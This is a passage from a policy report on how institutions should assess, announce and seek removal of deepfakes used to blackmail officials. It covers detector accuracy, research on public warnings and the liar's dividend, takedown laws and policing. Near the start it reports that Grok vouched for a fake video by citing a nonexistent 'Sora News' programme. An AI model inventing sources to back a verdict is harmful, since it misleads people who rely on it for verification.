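In July 2026 Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 tools on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. Only two commercial services, Neural Defend and Reality Defender, did well overall. Hive caught 30 per cent of the fakes, compared with 81 per cent in the 2025 test of political images. A tool's advertised accuracy therefore depends on the test files as well as the tool. One free detector was right 81 per cent of the time and caught every fake, but it also flagged 19 of the 21 real photographs as fake.

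General-purpose chatbots tend to make the opposite error and accept fakes as genuine. The four AI models Tan and colleagues tested never called a genuine photograph fake, but they caught only 5.9 per cent of the images from one of the strongest generators. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92 per cent of fake videos from OpenAI's own Sora, and Grok declared one authentic because it came from "Sora News", a programme that doesn't exist. Tan and colleagues also found that the four models tended to miss the same pictures, while people made different mistakes. Asking four chatbots is therefore little better than asking one, and a trained person's opinion adds more.

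### What a clean result is worth

The meaning of a detector's result depends on how likely the file was to be fake before the test. For example, a tool might flag 80 per cent of fakes and 10 per cent of genuine files. If 95 per cent of the files it checks are fake, as might happen in a bulk extortion campaign, then 1,000 files would include 950 fakes and 50 genuine files. The tool would miss 190 of the fakes and correctly leave 45 genuine files unflagged. Fakes would therefore make up 81 per cent of the 235 unflagged files, so a clean result would be a poor reason to treat such a file as genuine.

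If only half of the files are fake, the same tool leaves 100 fakes and 450 genuine files unflagged, and a clean file has an 18 per cent chance of being fake. The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let p be the share of such files that are fake, s the share of fakes the tool flags and f the share of genuine files it flags. The chance that an unflagged file is fake is then:

p × (1 − s) ÷ [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

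The table applies it to the 2026 results. The service figures come from the images that Deshmukh and colleagues chose, and the viewers are the people who watched the new AI videos in Shykula and colleagues' study.

| Who or what judges | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Unflagged file is fake, if 95% are | Unflagged file is fake, if half are | Flagged file is fake, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
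| Example tool | 80% | 10% | 81% | 18% | 89% |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 9.5% | 78% | 15% | 90% |
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 14.3% | 22% | 1% | 87% |
| Hive | 30.4% | 0% | 93% | 41% | 100% |
| Untrained viewers | 52.6% | 24.0% | 92% | 38% | 69% |

These figures are imprecise because the test used few images. Neural Defend missed one fake, and a second miss would raise its figure from 22 per cent to 36. Hive flagged none of the 21 genuine images, but a tool that wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine images would also flag none about one time in three. With a 5 per cent error rate, the 100 per cent in the last column would fall to 86.

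A flag can also mislead. Suppose only one file in twenty is fake, as might be true of recordings that reporters have already traced to a known source. Only 30 per cent of the files that the example tool flags would then be fake. A minister caught on a genuine tape could probably find a detector that flags it and cite the result as evidence that the tape is fake.

The earlier checks give the examiner a value for p, which is the main reason to do them before running any software. If a picture matches eleven others, p starts far above 95 per cent. The deputy minister's still image matches no others and came with a demand for an official act, so the examiner might start p at one half.

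If the example tool does not flag it, the chance that it is fake falls to 18 per cent, or odds of 2 to 9. Suppose the examiner then learns that she was in another city on the date shown in the corner of the still. The examiner judges this contradiction ten times likelier if the film is fake than if it is genuine, allowing for the possibility that someone put the wrong date on real footage. The odds become 20 to 9, a 69 per cent chance of a fake. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Still, one record can outweigh a software result that found nothing suspicious, though 69 per cent falls short of proof.

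### A verdict the institution can publish

An office that can only answer "real" or "fake" will feel pressure to guess. Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting synthetic origin as "inconclusive" unless the laboratory has tested its detector on material in the same language as the case material, with similar recording quality and length. An institution could apply the same caution to all material by publishing a scale such as this one before a case arises.

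| Verdict | The least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Fake | The source picture, matching copies with different faces, or independent records that rule the scene out |
| Probably fake | A date or place that records contradict, or a generator's watermark or signed record, with nothing important pointing the other way |
| Inconclusive | Detection software or appearance alone, or checks that conflict |
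| Probably genuine | The original file with an intact history, and records that fit |
| Genuine but misleading | A real recording that someone cut, miscaptioned or staged |

Software results can strengthen a verdict, but they are not enough on their own to change it from "inconclusive". When the office publishes a verdict, it should list the checks it used so that outsiders can repeat them where possible. If one of those checks matched the wallpaper in an intimate picture, for example, the office can publish only the part of the picture that shows the wallpaper. When hackers release genuine and altered documents together, each document needs its own verdict.

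The examiner's scale has to include "probably genuine", even though that will be the hardest verdict to publish. People won't trust an office that clears one of its own members if "fake" is the only verdict on its scale. In most private threats there will be no reason to publish the finding, and it can stay with the few people who need it.

### Calling something fake too early

Pressure to deny the material comes quickly, especially when the official sincerely insists that the event never happened. Even experienced people can mistake genuine material for fake. By one account, the head of MI5 thought that the genuine photographs of Anthony Courtney were fakes. CSIS noted in 2024 that people were increasingly dismissing authentic media as AI-generated, particularly in elections and in the war between Israel and Hamas.

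If a ministry announces that a video is fake and a reporter then finds the original camera file, coverage will shift from the official to the ministry's honesty. The ministry's denial of the next video, which may really be fake, will also be less credible. Announcing that a fake is genuine harms an innocent person and does what the forger wanted. The office can avoid both mistakes by calling the material "inconclusive" until it has enough evidence for a firmer verdict.

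Many readers will take an honest "we cannot yet say" as a confession, and shortly before a vote a firmer verdict may come too late. Offices therefore have reason to arrange access to records and examiners in advance, so that the early checks go faster. Examiners may be scarce, since the Czech study reports that only three people in the whole country did this kind of voice comparison. An office that starts looking for one on the day a recording appears will probably have to wait.

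### Who should decide

The official depicted should give her account and hand over any evidence she has. Neither she nor her minister, political staff or press office should decide whether the material is fake, because they all have a stake in the answer. A superior may want her cleared or removed whatever the facts, and may even be behind the threat. The company that sells the detector also has an interest in the result it gives.

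The institution could instead name two people in advance. An examiner from outside the ministry, for example from a police or university laboratory, would judge the file. A senior career official outside the deputy minister's line of management would get answers from the people who hold the travel and building records, and would sign the verdict with the examiner. If they disagree, the verdict is "inconclusive". Both should write down their reasons and the date, and neither should pass the picture to anyone who only needs the conclusion. No study has compared ways of organising this decision, so the case for keeping it separate from people with a stake in it rests on reasoning.

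When the video of the deputy minister comes out on Friday afternoon, the examiner has evidence that contradicts its date, but the software has found no sign of fakery and no source picture has turned up. The two people responsible for the decision choose "inconclusive" over "probably fake" because of the software result and because someone could have put the wrong date on real footage. They keep searching for the room shown in the video.

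## Telling the public

By Friday evening reporters are asking the ministry about the deputy minister's video, and the examiners' verdict is still "inconclusive". The ministry can say nothing, call the video a fake, or let an outside body speak. Earlier in the week it could have told the public about the video before the sender released it. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly by asking people to judge invented politicians or mock trials. There are few real cases, and usually no one can know what would have happened if the target had chosen differently.

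### Saying nothing

Staying silent avoids drawing new people's attention to the material, and the harm from a fake may fade without a response. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that in American and Dutch experiments with fakes of Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma, most of the damage to their reputations was gone within a week. Seeing the video twice deepened the damage among the Americans, so an office that replays a clip to deny it may add to the harm.

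Those participants watched the clip in a survey, where no opponents were reposting it every day. A week is also too long to wait if the vote is only days away. The damage was worst among people who had liked the politician beforehand, the voters a candidate most needs to keep.

### Disclosing before publication

Advance disclosure means telling employers or the public about damaging or fake material before the adversary publishes it. It is the only public response that can weaken a private threat, because it lowers L, the loss from exposure, while the blackmailer is still waiting for an answer. Joseph Alsop disclosed privately, in a written confession to the American authorities. Telling the public reaches more people, and the target can't take it back.

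Lawyers call a similar tactic "stealing thunder": revealing bad news about your own side before your opponent does. In 1993 the psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it on mock jurors in two experiments. In the first, 257 students followed a criminal trial. One group never learned a damaging fact about the defendant, another heard it from the prosecutor, and a third heard it from the defence lawyer before the prosecutor repeated it. In the second, 148 students heard a civil trial in which the damaging fact concerned the plaintiff's main witness. In both, the fact did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first, apparently because jurors found that side more credible.

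Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, found that the advantage of disclosing damaging information first disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. A political opponent could easily do the same.

The trials also differ from an official's situation in two ways. Jurors who heard the fact from the defence would also hear it from the prosecutor, whereas a blackmailer may never publish. The bad news in the trials was also true. An official who discloses a fake has no fault to admit, and so may not gain the credibility that comes from admitting one.

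Governments have also tried disclosing fakes in advance. On 3 February 2022 American officials said that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invasion. They published no evidence, and a reporter challenged the State Department's spokesman about that on camera. Russia invaded three weeks later without using a video like the one described. The warning may have made the plan useless, or Russia may have dropped it for other reasons or never settled on it. Such warnings are hard to evaluate, because a fake would also fail to appear if none had been planned.

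The Malaysian politicians who received extortion emails in September 2025 suffered little harm from disclosing them. Within about two days, three members of parliament from the same party had said publicly that they were targets, and two more politicians followed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DAP MP, PKR assemblyman blackmailed over doctored sex video*. One of the two, the state assemblyman Najwan Halimi, wrote on Facebook that he had reported the threat to the communications regulator and that the sender seemed to be using the same method on all of them. They had nothing to admit, and the matching pictures showed that the material was fake, so their experience is a poor guide for someone who faces a unique recording that is partly true.

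### Péter Magyar's statement

Péter Magyar, the leader of the Hungarian opposition party Tisza, was in that harder position. In February 2026, two months before a parliamentary election, a website appeared under the name of his deputy, Márk Radnai, though it was not Radnai's. It showed a black-and-white picture of an empty bed, apparently from a security camera, with the words "coming soon". After days of speculation, Magyar posted a video about it on 12 February, according to DW (2026).

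Péter Magyar said that he had had consensual sex with his then girlfriend, Evelin Vogel, in a Budapest flat in August 2024. He suspected that Fidesz, the governing party, planned to release a recording made "with secret service equipment and possibly faked" (Euronews, 2026). According to Bábel's *Radnaimark.hu* (2026), an investigation for the Hungarian news site 444, he also said that he had seen drugs in the flat but had not touched them, and that anyone who published a recording should publish it uncut. In Telex's *Péter Magyar accuses Fidesz of Russian-style smear campaign* (2026), he demands a criminal investigation into whoever ordered the operation, and Vogel says that she knew nothing about a camera and would take legal action with him.

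No recording came out, and Bábel writes that the site never published anything of substance. According to RTL's *Kubatov Gábor embere készíthette a Magyar Péter elleni lejáratófotót a 444 szerint* (2026), 444 reported in October that a man linked to Gábor Kubatov, a senior Fidesz politician, had probably taken the picture of the bed more than a year after Magyar's visit. Fidesz denies that Kubatov was involved. If 444 is right, the picture did not come from a film of that night, and it is still unknown whether any such film existed.

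Tisza won the election and Magyar became prime minister, but this is weak evidence that his statement helped, because the party already led in the polls when he spoke, according to Reuters' *Hungary opposition leader flags possible illicit video release ahead of election* (2026). The statement may have made a real film less useful to his opponents, or it may have confirmed a story they could not otherwise have proved. The day after he spoke, the pro-government newspaper Magyar Nemzet offered to show readers what had happened at his "drug-fuelled" party. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian opposition leader under pressure from alleged Russian-style compromat* (2026) reported that he had acknowledged the existence of a sex tape, though no one had established that there was one. It also cited analysts who thought he was taking a political risk to regain control of the story.

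He worded most of the statement carefully. He admitted what he knew to be true, so a genuine film of the night would not have contradicted him. He also asked for the uncut recording, which gave the public a reason to distrust a short clip. The phrase "possibly faked" was less careful, because he had not seen a recording and the phrase would have cast doubt on a genuine one too.

### What a warning can repair

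Once a fake is out, telling people it is fake helps but does not undo all the harm. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which an invented local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. Some viewers first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

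In the first experiment, 53 per cent of the 75 people who had read the warning still judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 12 per cent of the 100 in the control group. They also rated him less suitable for a public post. Of the 52 warned viewers who agreed that the video was a deepfake, 28 still relied on it to find him guilty.

The second experiment, with 275 people, added a general warning that deepfakes exist and also tested both warnings on a genuine version of the video, in which an actor played Carter. The third, with 223 British participants, replaced Carter with an invented vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. The table shows the share of each group who believed the accusation because of the video.

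| Video | No warning | "Deepfakes exist" | "This is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, fake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, genuine | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In the second experiment's control group, 10.4 per cent thought Carter guilty. Beyond that baseline, the fake persuaded about 76 per cent of viewers without a warning and about 37 per cent with a specific one, so the specific warning roughly halved the effect. The general warning did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it made them judge Carter less harshly, even when the confession was genuine. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. In the American and Dutch experiments, tips on spotting false news did almost nothing.

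The groups in these experiments were small, mostly between 34 and 60 people. Carter was also a character in a story, and some viewers may have treated the fake as a clue to the plot. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested the idea again with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. A deepfake witness accused an invented local politician of driving away from a crash. A warning that the video was probably false lowered ratings of his guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those given by people who had only read about the crash. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together with the warning, this removed only about half of the video's effect.

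Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep relying on a fake after a warning because the warning discredits their only explanation of who caused the crash without supplying another. This would explain why a bare "this is fake" does so little for an official, since viewers who accept it still don't know why a film of her exists. It may help more to explain who made the fake, what they wanted and how examiners found out, though Spearing and colleagues have only proposed testing such additions.

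Corrections by journalists have had mixed results. In Dan's experiment, they reduced the damage to an innocent politician. Petrova reports that in the American and Dutch study, point-by-point fact-checks made people less likely to believe the video but did not restore their opinion of the politician. A good correction is likely to change what people think happened more than how they feel about the person.

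A target whose words have been faked can publicly say the opposite. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, and he dismissed it as a "childish provocation". Clark and Lewandowsky call this a near miss, largely because the fake was poor. The public could also see that he was still fighting. An official shown in a faked sex video has no similar visible evidence to disprove it.

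### When the recording is real

A guilty official can issue the same denial and hope that people will doubt the real evidence, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments on this effect, conducted with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real offensive remark by one of four former politicians. Most then saw either no response or a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was fake. One version said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

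When the evidence was text, both versions of the claim raised support for the politician, the first by about 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21, which researchers in this field count as medium effects. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people opposed the politician when he stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when he claimed the evidence was fake. When the evidence was video, the claim did not detectably raise support in three of four tests. In the fourth, run just after the elections of November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

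Another of the experiments compared three responses to a scandal reported in text. Calling the report fake worked better than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations. A plain denial fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either. So an official exposed by a document has a selfish reason to call it a forgery, but in 2021 and 2022 an official exposed on video had little reason to do the same.

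That may have changed, because those experiments came before convincing video generators were widely available. In early 2024 Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim, and both scored 3.0 after the apology.

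The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so some of the gap between the lie and the apology must come from the damage done by admitting to being drunk at work. This damage probably explains most of the gap, since only about a sixth of it came through viewers judging the video to be manipulated. The sample was also small and consisted mostly of students who did not know the politicians. The experiment is good evidence that lying about a video can work better than apologising, but weaker evidence that it can work better than saying nothing.

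Schiff and colleagues recount that in 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. In one of their experiments, a fact-check that rejected a politician's claim of this kind removed what he had gained from it, though the gain had been small.

Investigations of some recordings never reach a clear conclusion. In 2019, explicit clips circulated in Malaysia that were said to show Mohamed Azmin Ali, then deputy president of the People's Justice Party (PKR). He denied it and called the clips a political conspiracy. The police chief said specialists thought the video was probably authentic, but facial recognition could not confirm who was in it, so its authenticity did not settle the allegation against Azmin. According to Sinar Daily, the dispute deepened the split in his party,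 and in 2020 he and several other members of parliament defected, which brought down the government. Rivalry in the party began before the video, so it is uncertain how much the video contributed.

When a case is unsettled, the allegation can also spread to other people. Schiff and colleagues cite a disputed Malaysian sex video but name a deputy minister, Shamsul Iskander, as the man it allegedly exposed. They probably mean the Azmin video, since the man who claimed to appear in it with Azmin had worked for Shamsul.

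### The price of a wrong denial

The person who lies about a recording gets the benefit, and the institution pays for it later. Suppose that before anyone speaks, people think a recording is as likely to be fake as genuine. They believe that the ministry always calls a fake a fake, and that it also calls a share w of genuine recordings fake. When the ministry says "fake", the chance that it is right is:

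1 ÷ (1 + w)

If the ministry has never denied a genuine recording, w is zero and people can rely on its denials completely. If w is 0.1, the chance that a recording it denies is fake is 91 per cent. If w is 0.5, because the ministry has denied one of the two genuine recordings it has faced, the chance is 67 per cent. If w is 1, the chance is 50 per cent, which is what people thought before the ministry spoke, so its denial gives them no information even when it is true.

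When an official falsely calls a real recording fake, the loss of credibility falls on whoever next needs the public to believe a denial, perhaps a junior official who has done nothing wrong. This is the strongest reason for having someone other than the person in the recording decide whether to call it fake, since the person recorded may have retired by the time the damage shows. The size of the loss is inferred, however. Schiff and colleagues found that a single false claim did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, but they did not test repeated claims by politicians.

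### Letting someone else speak

An outside body has less reason to lie, so people should in principle assign it a lower w, but there is little evidence that they do. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, the warning seemed to come from the social media platform. Most viewers who thought the video was fake cited faults in the picture, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. It is still unknown whether they would have trusted police, a court or a newspaper more.

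Which body should tell the public depends on who the suspect is. Singapore's government could speak for its staff in 2024 because nobody thought it had sent the emails. Magyar accused people linked to the government, so a Hungarian ministry or police force could hardly have cleared him convincingly. Reporters investigated instead, and their account of the photograph came six months after the vote.

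An outside body that begins work when the recording appears will probably be too late for an election. An institution can save time by agreeing beforehand who will speak, what evidence they will see and how soon they will make a statement, even if only to say they have no answer yet. The body must also be free to publish a finding that hurts the official.

### A rule for deciding

A public statement reaches people who would never have seen the fake. Suppose that everyone who learns of the fake also hears the statement, and that the statement halves the harm to each of them, as the specific warning roughly did in the experiments. Speaking then does less harm than silence if it less than doubles the number of people who learn of the fake.

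If 300 people have seen a picture on an obscure site and a press release would bring it to the attention of 50,000, the ministry should not issue one. If 40,000 have seen it and a release would reach another 10,000, the ministry should issue one. The rule errs towards silence, because someone who only reads that a fake exists probably thinks less badly of the official than someone who has seen it. The rule also assumes that the ministry knows how many people have seen the picture. That number can go from 300 to 40,000 overnight, so the ministry needs to keep counting.

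The remaining parts of the rule are timing and proof. The entries below are based partly on the experiments and partly on reasoning, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Who has the material, and when | Strong proof that it is fake | No firm verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target, with no vote or ruling near | No public statement | No public statement |
| Only the target, but release looks likely just before a vote | Disclose it first, with the proof | Brief the outside body and disclose only facts that will stand whatever it finds |
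| Many officials, each with a similar threat | Publish a warning and show how the pictures match | Publish the wording of the threat and ask others to come forward |
| A few neighbours or colleagues | Write to them, with the proof | Tell them that someone is examining it |
| The press or a large audience | Call it fake, show the proof and explain the motive | Say "inconclusive", give the confirmed facts and promise a date for the next statement |

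If the examiners conclude that the material is genuine, the office should not call it fake, even if the official wants it to. It can still say that someone used the material to threaten her, and it can decline to discuss a lawful private matter.

The deputy minister's video belongs in the bottom row, on the right. On Wednesday nobody outside the ministry and the police had seen it, so a public announcement would have spread an accusation that the sender might never have made. By Friday evening it is on several news sites. The police agree that the ministry can mention the threat, and the press office finishes the statement it prepared on Wednesday:

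"On Tuesday evening someone sent the deputy minister a threat and told her to take a particular decision on a pipeline permit. She reported it at once and had no further part in the decision. A video has now appeared. The date shown on it conflicts with independent records, but the examiners have not yet established whether it is genuine. They will report again on Monday."

The statement leaves out the word "fake", so the ministry will not have to withdraw it if the video turns out to be real. It also gives viewers another explanation for why the video is circulating, which the ministry can prove tonight from the email and the duty officer's log.

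## Removing the material and punishing those responsible

On Friday night the deputy minister can ask websites to remove the video while the police look for the sender. Their chances of success depend on what the video shows, which sites carry it and where the sender lives.

### What an official can have removed

In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image or video, genuine or fake, after the person shown reports that it was published without their consent. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty took effect on 19 May 2026. It applies to websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. The Act does not require the person shown to be American, so a minister in another country can send a request, although US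 regulators may not press a platform as hard on a foreigner's behalf.

A removal request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the person shown believes in good faith that she did not consent. Anyone she authorises can send it, so she doesn't have to search for copies herself, and an institution could ask senior officials to sign the authorisation in advance. The request need not state whether the image is genuine, so the deputy minister can send one while the examiners' verdict is still "inconclusive". Her office should first give the police the page's address and a saved copy, because removal may destroy evidence.

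The Act covers only intimate images, so it does not require platforms to remove a forged bank statement, a cloned voice agreeing to sell a vote or a faked film of a bribe. It also excludes email and sites that mainly publish material they have chosen themselves, which would include most newspapers. The deputy minister could not use it against the copies on news sites or a picture that someone emailed to her husband.

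The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the 48-hour deadline. Its guide *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. Victims can report a platform that misses the deadline at TakeItDown.ftc.gov (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reported that in May the agency sent warning letters, which are not fines, to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that appeared to give victims no way to request removal. Nobody seems to have published how often platforms meet the deadline.

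Officials should be wary of firms that offer to do this for a fee. In October the FTC (2026) sued a company selling "sextortion relief", alleging that it misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

American states add their own rules. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) counts 63 laws in 44 states. New York lets a victim ask a court to order a website to remove an image permanently, and Texas makes it a crime to create an intimate deepfake without consent.

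In Britain, the regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess and reduce their users' exposure to content that is already illegal under British criminal law. By early 2026 Ofcom had sent formal information notices to the message board 4chan and one other site, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). These notices require a site to answer questions but do not require it to remove images.

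Neither of the European Union's two new rules gives an official a way to have a picture removed. The first requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The marks may help an examiner if the forger's tool adds them.

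The second rule bans AI tools that undress real people in pictures. It also took effect on 2 December, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) explains that it covers tools built for this purpose, as well as general tools that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could close some of the apps that Shultz's audit found linked beside politicians' photographs. But when the European Parliament voted in June, only eight member states had named the authorities to enforce it.

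### Whether removal works

Removal depends on the site's cooperation. In The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, a South Korean media regulator says that overseas sites rarely comply with requests and that nothing can force them to. When they don't comply, his agency asks internet providers to block the page within South Korea. This may be enough for an official who worries mostly about neighbours and colleagues seeing the material, but the original stays online, and people can still reach or repost it through foreign servers.

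Laws also seem to deter poorly where they differ between countries. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities that make fake intimate images, quotes a 4chan user who reassured others in August 2025 that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in Britain. The user may have been wrong about the law, but people were comparing countries' rules to find gaps. The study concludes that platforms have to act, but that this will not be enough unless they coordinate. Shultz's audit also found that women were no less exposed in countries with deepfake laws, though some of those laws, such as Italy's, were new.

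### What removal does to a threat

A takedown happens after publication, so it cannot reduce the chance that someone will send a threat, which costs the sender almost nothing. It can reduce L, the target's loss if the material comes out. Let a be the share of the harm that would come after the platform's 48 hours are up, and s the chance that the platform removes the material. The loss is then:

L × (1 − a × s)

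In the deputy minister's original example, L was 100, she would accept a loss of at most half of L to avoid publication, and approving the permit meant a loss of 30. The values of a and s below are invented.

| Situation | a | s | L after removal | Largest cost worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Large social media platform, no vote near | 0.7 | 0.8 | 44 | 22 |
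| Overseas site that ignores most requests | 0.7 | 0.2 | 86 | 43 |
| Large platform, three days before a vote | 0.2 | 0.8 | 84 | 42 |

Removal changes her decision only in the second row, because approving the permit costs more than 22. Before a vote, the 48 hours take up most of the time that matters. The American duty also covers only identical copies, so a forger who posts a newly generated version may be able to restart the 48-hour period.

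Removal can help a target refuse a blackmailer's demand only if she knows it is possible while she is deciding. The duty officer should tell her on the first evening what the platforms would have to take down and how quickly, without promising that they will comply.

### Whom the police catch

South Korean police caught 3,557 people for cybersexual violence between November 2024 and October 2025, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025). Deepfakes were the largest category, with 1,553 cases. By a broader count, police identified 1,827 deepfake-related offences, took action on 1,462 and arrested 1,438 people, formally detaining 72 of them.

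These figures are encouraging for an official whose harasser lives nearby, but less so for one facing a foreign gang. About half of the 3,557 were teenagers. A Seoul police officer told an Amnesty International Korea forum that many seemed to treat the fakes as entertainment to share with friends, according to The Korea Times. One 15-year-old had made 590 videos of female celebrities. Neither report gives the number of victims who held public office.

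South Korea also widened its sexual deepfake offence in October 2024. Prosecutors no longer need to prove intent to distribute, and possessing or viewing a sexual deepfake is a crime. Under a law like this, Australian police could probably have charged the man who kept fakes of at least 16 civil servants on his phone but never shared them.

Police depend on foreign companies for data on suspects abroad. South Korean police received responses to about 15,466 (58 per cent) of the 26,697 data requests they sent to foreign messaging services and platforms. An extortionist who writes by email and then moves the target to WhatsApp leaves traces with two companies. If each company independently answered 58 per cent of requests, police would hear from both about a third of the time, and the answers might lead to false names. South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cross-border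 cybercrime investigations, although the Council of Europe invited it to join in 2023.

Police can trace suspects much more easily when money passes through a bank account. Several politicians, including Singapore's foreign minister, received extortion letters in spring 2024, according to The Straits Times. One victim sent money to a bank account, and a two-week police operation identified 12 people suspected of supplying accounts, SIM cards or log-ins. They allegedly received or expected commissions. Police recovered at least S$115,000, some of it apparently linked to other scams, so the same suppliers may have served several gangs.

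Prosecutors charged one of the 12, a 23-year-old Vietnamese woman, with facilitating unauthorised access to a computer, which carries up to two years in prison. She allegedly changed the phone number and email address on a bank account and passed its log-in details to someone called "Tuan Hung" and other unknown people. She had not entered a plea when the newspaper reported the charge, and no verdict seems to be public.

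Police reach account holders more often than senders because account holders live in the country, their names are in bank records, and the money has to pass through their accounts. The sender may never have entered the country and can replace a lost account cheaply, so an arrest can interrupt payments without stopping the letters.

The later campaigns left investigators fewer leads. The senders in Malaysia and in Singapore's second wave demanded cryptocurrency, and nobody is known to have paid. No arrests seem to have been reported in the Malaysian, Hong Kong or Macau inquiries. Vietnamese police did report arrests, but the gang there had bought SIM cards and delivered letters inside the country.

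If police identify the sender, American prosecutors can bring charges over demands for official acts as well as for money. Threatening to publish an intimate forgery of an adult online in order to intimidate, coerce or extort carries up to 18 months in prison. The maximum is two years if the image is genuine, so an "inconclusive" finding on whether it is real could complicate the charge. The forgery must also look authentic to a reasonable person, so a crude cheapfake may not be covered. Prosecutors can use other laws as well, such as those on extortion.

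### South Korea's election rules

South Korea's election law covers more than sexual fakes. It bans making or distributing realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before a vote. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March. Anyone who doctors a video to get a candidate elected or defeated faces up to five years in prison or a 30-million-won fine (about $21,000), according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*.

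| Election | Deletion requests for deepfakes | People investigated | People sent to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2024 | 388 | No figure | No figure |
| Presidential, 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, 2026 | Over 10,300 by 28 May | 87 | 26 |

In 2026 the authorities made more than 100 deletion requests for every person whom police investigated over a deepfake. The deletion figure comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, and the counts of people come from Choi (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* ("Police investigate 8,192 in first sole charge of election crime"). One person can post many videos, so the ratio does not show what share of offenders escaped investigation. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily (*Deepfakes, real votes*, 2026) that people often share fakes in closed online spaces, where enforcement is harder.

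The time limit also hinders investigators. Police generally have six months from election day to finish an election case, and for the June vote that period ended on 3 December. If a foreign company takes five months to answer a data request, police have almost no time to use the reply.

The first person the authorities reported under the new rule was a would-be candidate in their 50s who had circulated a video that seemed to show them on the cover of Time magazine. A court in Ulsan imposed a fine of 2 million won, or about $1,400, according to Segye Ilbo (2026). The conviction shows that courts will apply the rule to a known candidate for self-promotion that smears no one, but such a case is much easier than one that requires finding an anonymous attacker.

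In August police sought arrest warrants for four people, three of them current or former civil servants, over deepfake videos and alleged official interference in a provincial governor's campaign, as Seoul Shinmun's *'관권선거·딥페이크 의혹' 경찰, 박완수 캠프 관계자 4명 구속영장 신청* (2026) reported. A ministry investigating a fake should therefore not assume that an outsider made it.

### Removal requests against true reporting

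An official can also use a right to quick removal to hide something. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that intimate images published without consent do serious harm but calls the American law "a weapon of mass censorship".

The law's incentives support part of this objection. A platform that wrongly keeps an image up risks a penalty, while the Act shields it from claims over images it removes in good faith when their publication appears unlawful. If the FTC pursued one failure in 1,000, the expected penalty would be about $53 per failure. A platform for which a post is worth a dollar would then do better to remove it whenever the request has more than about a 2 per cent chance of being valid. The Act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting and sets no specific penalty for a false request.

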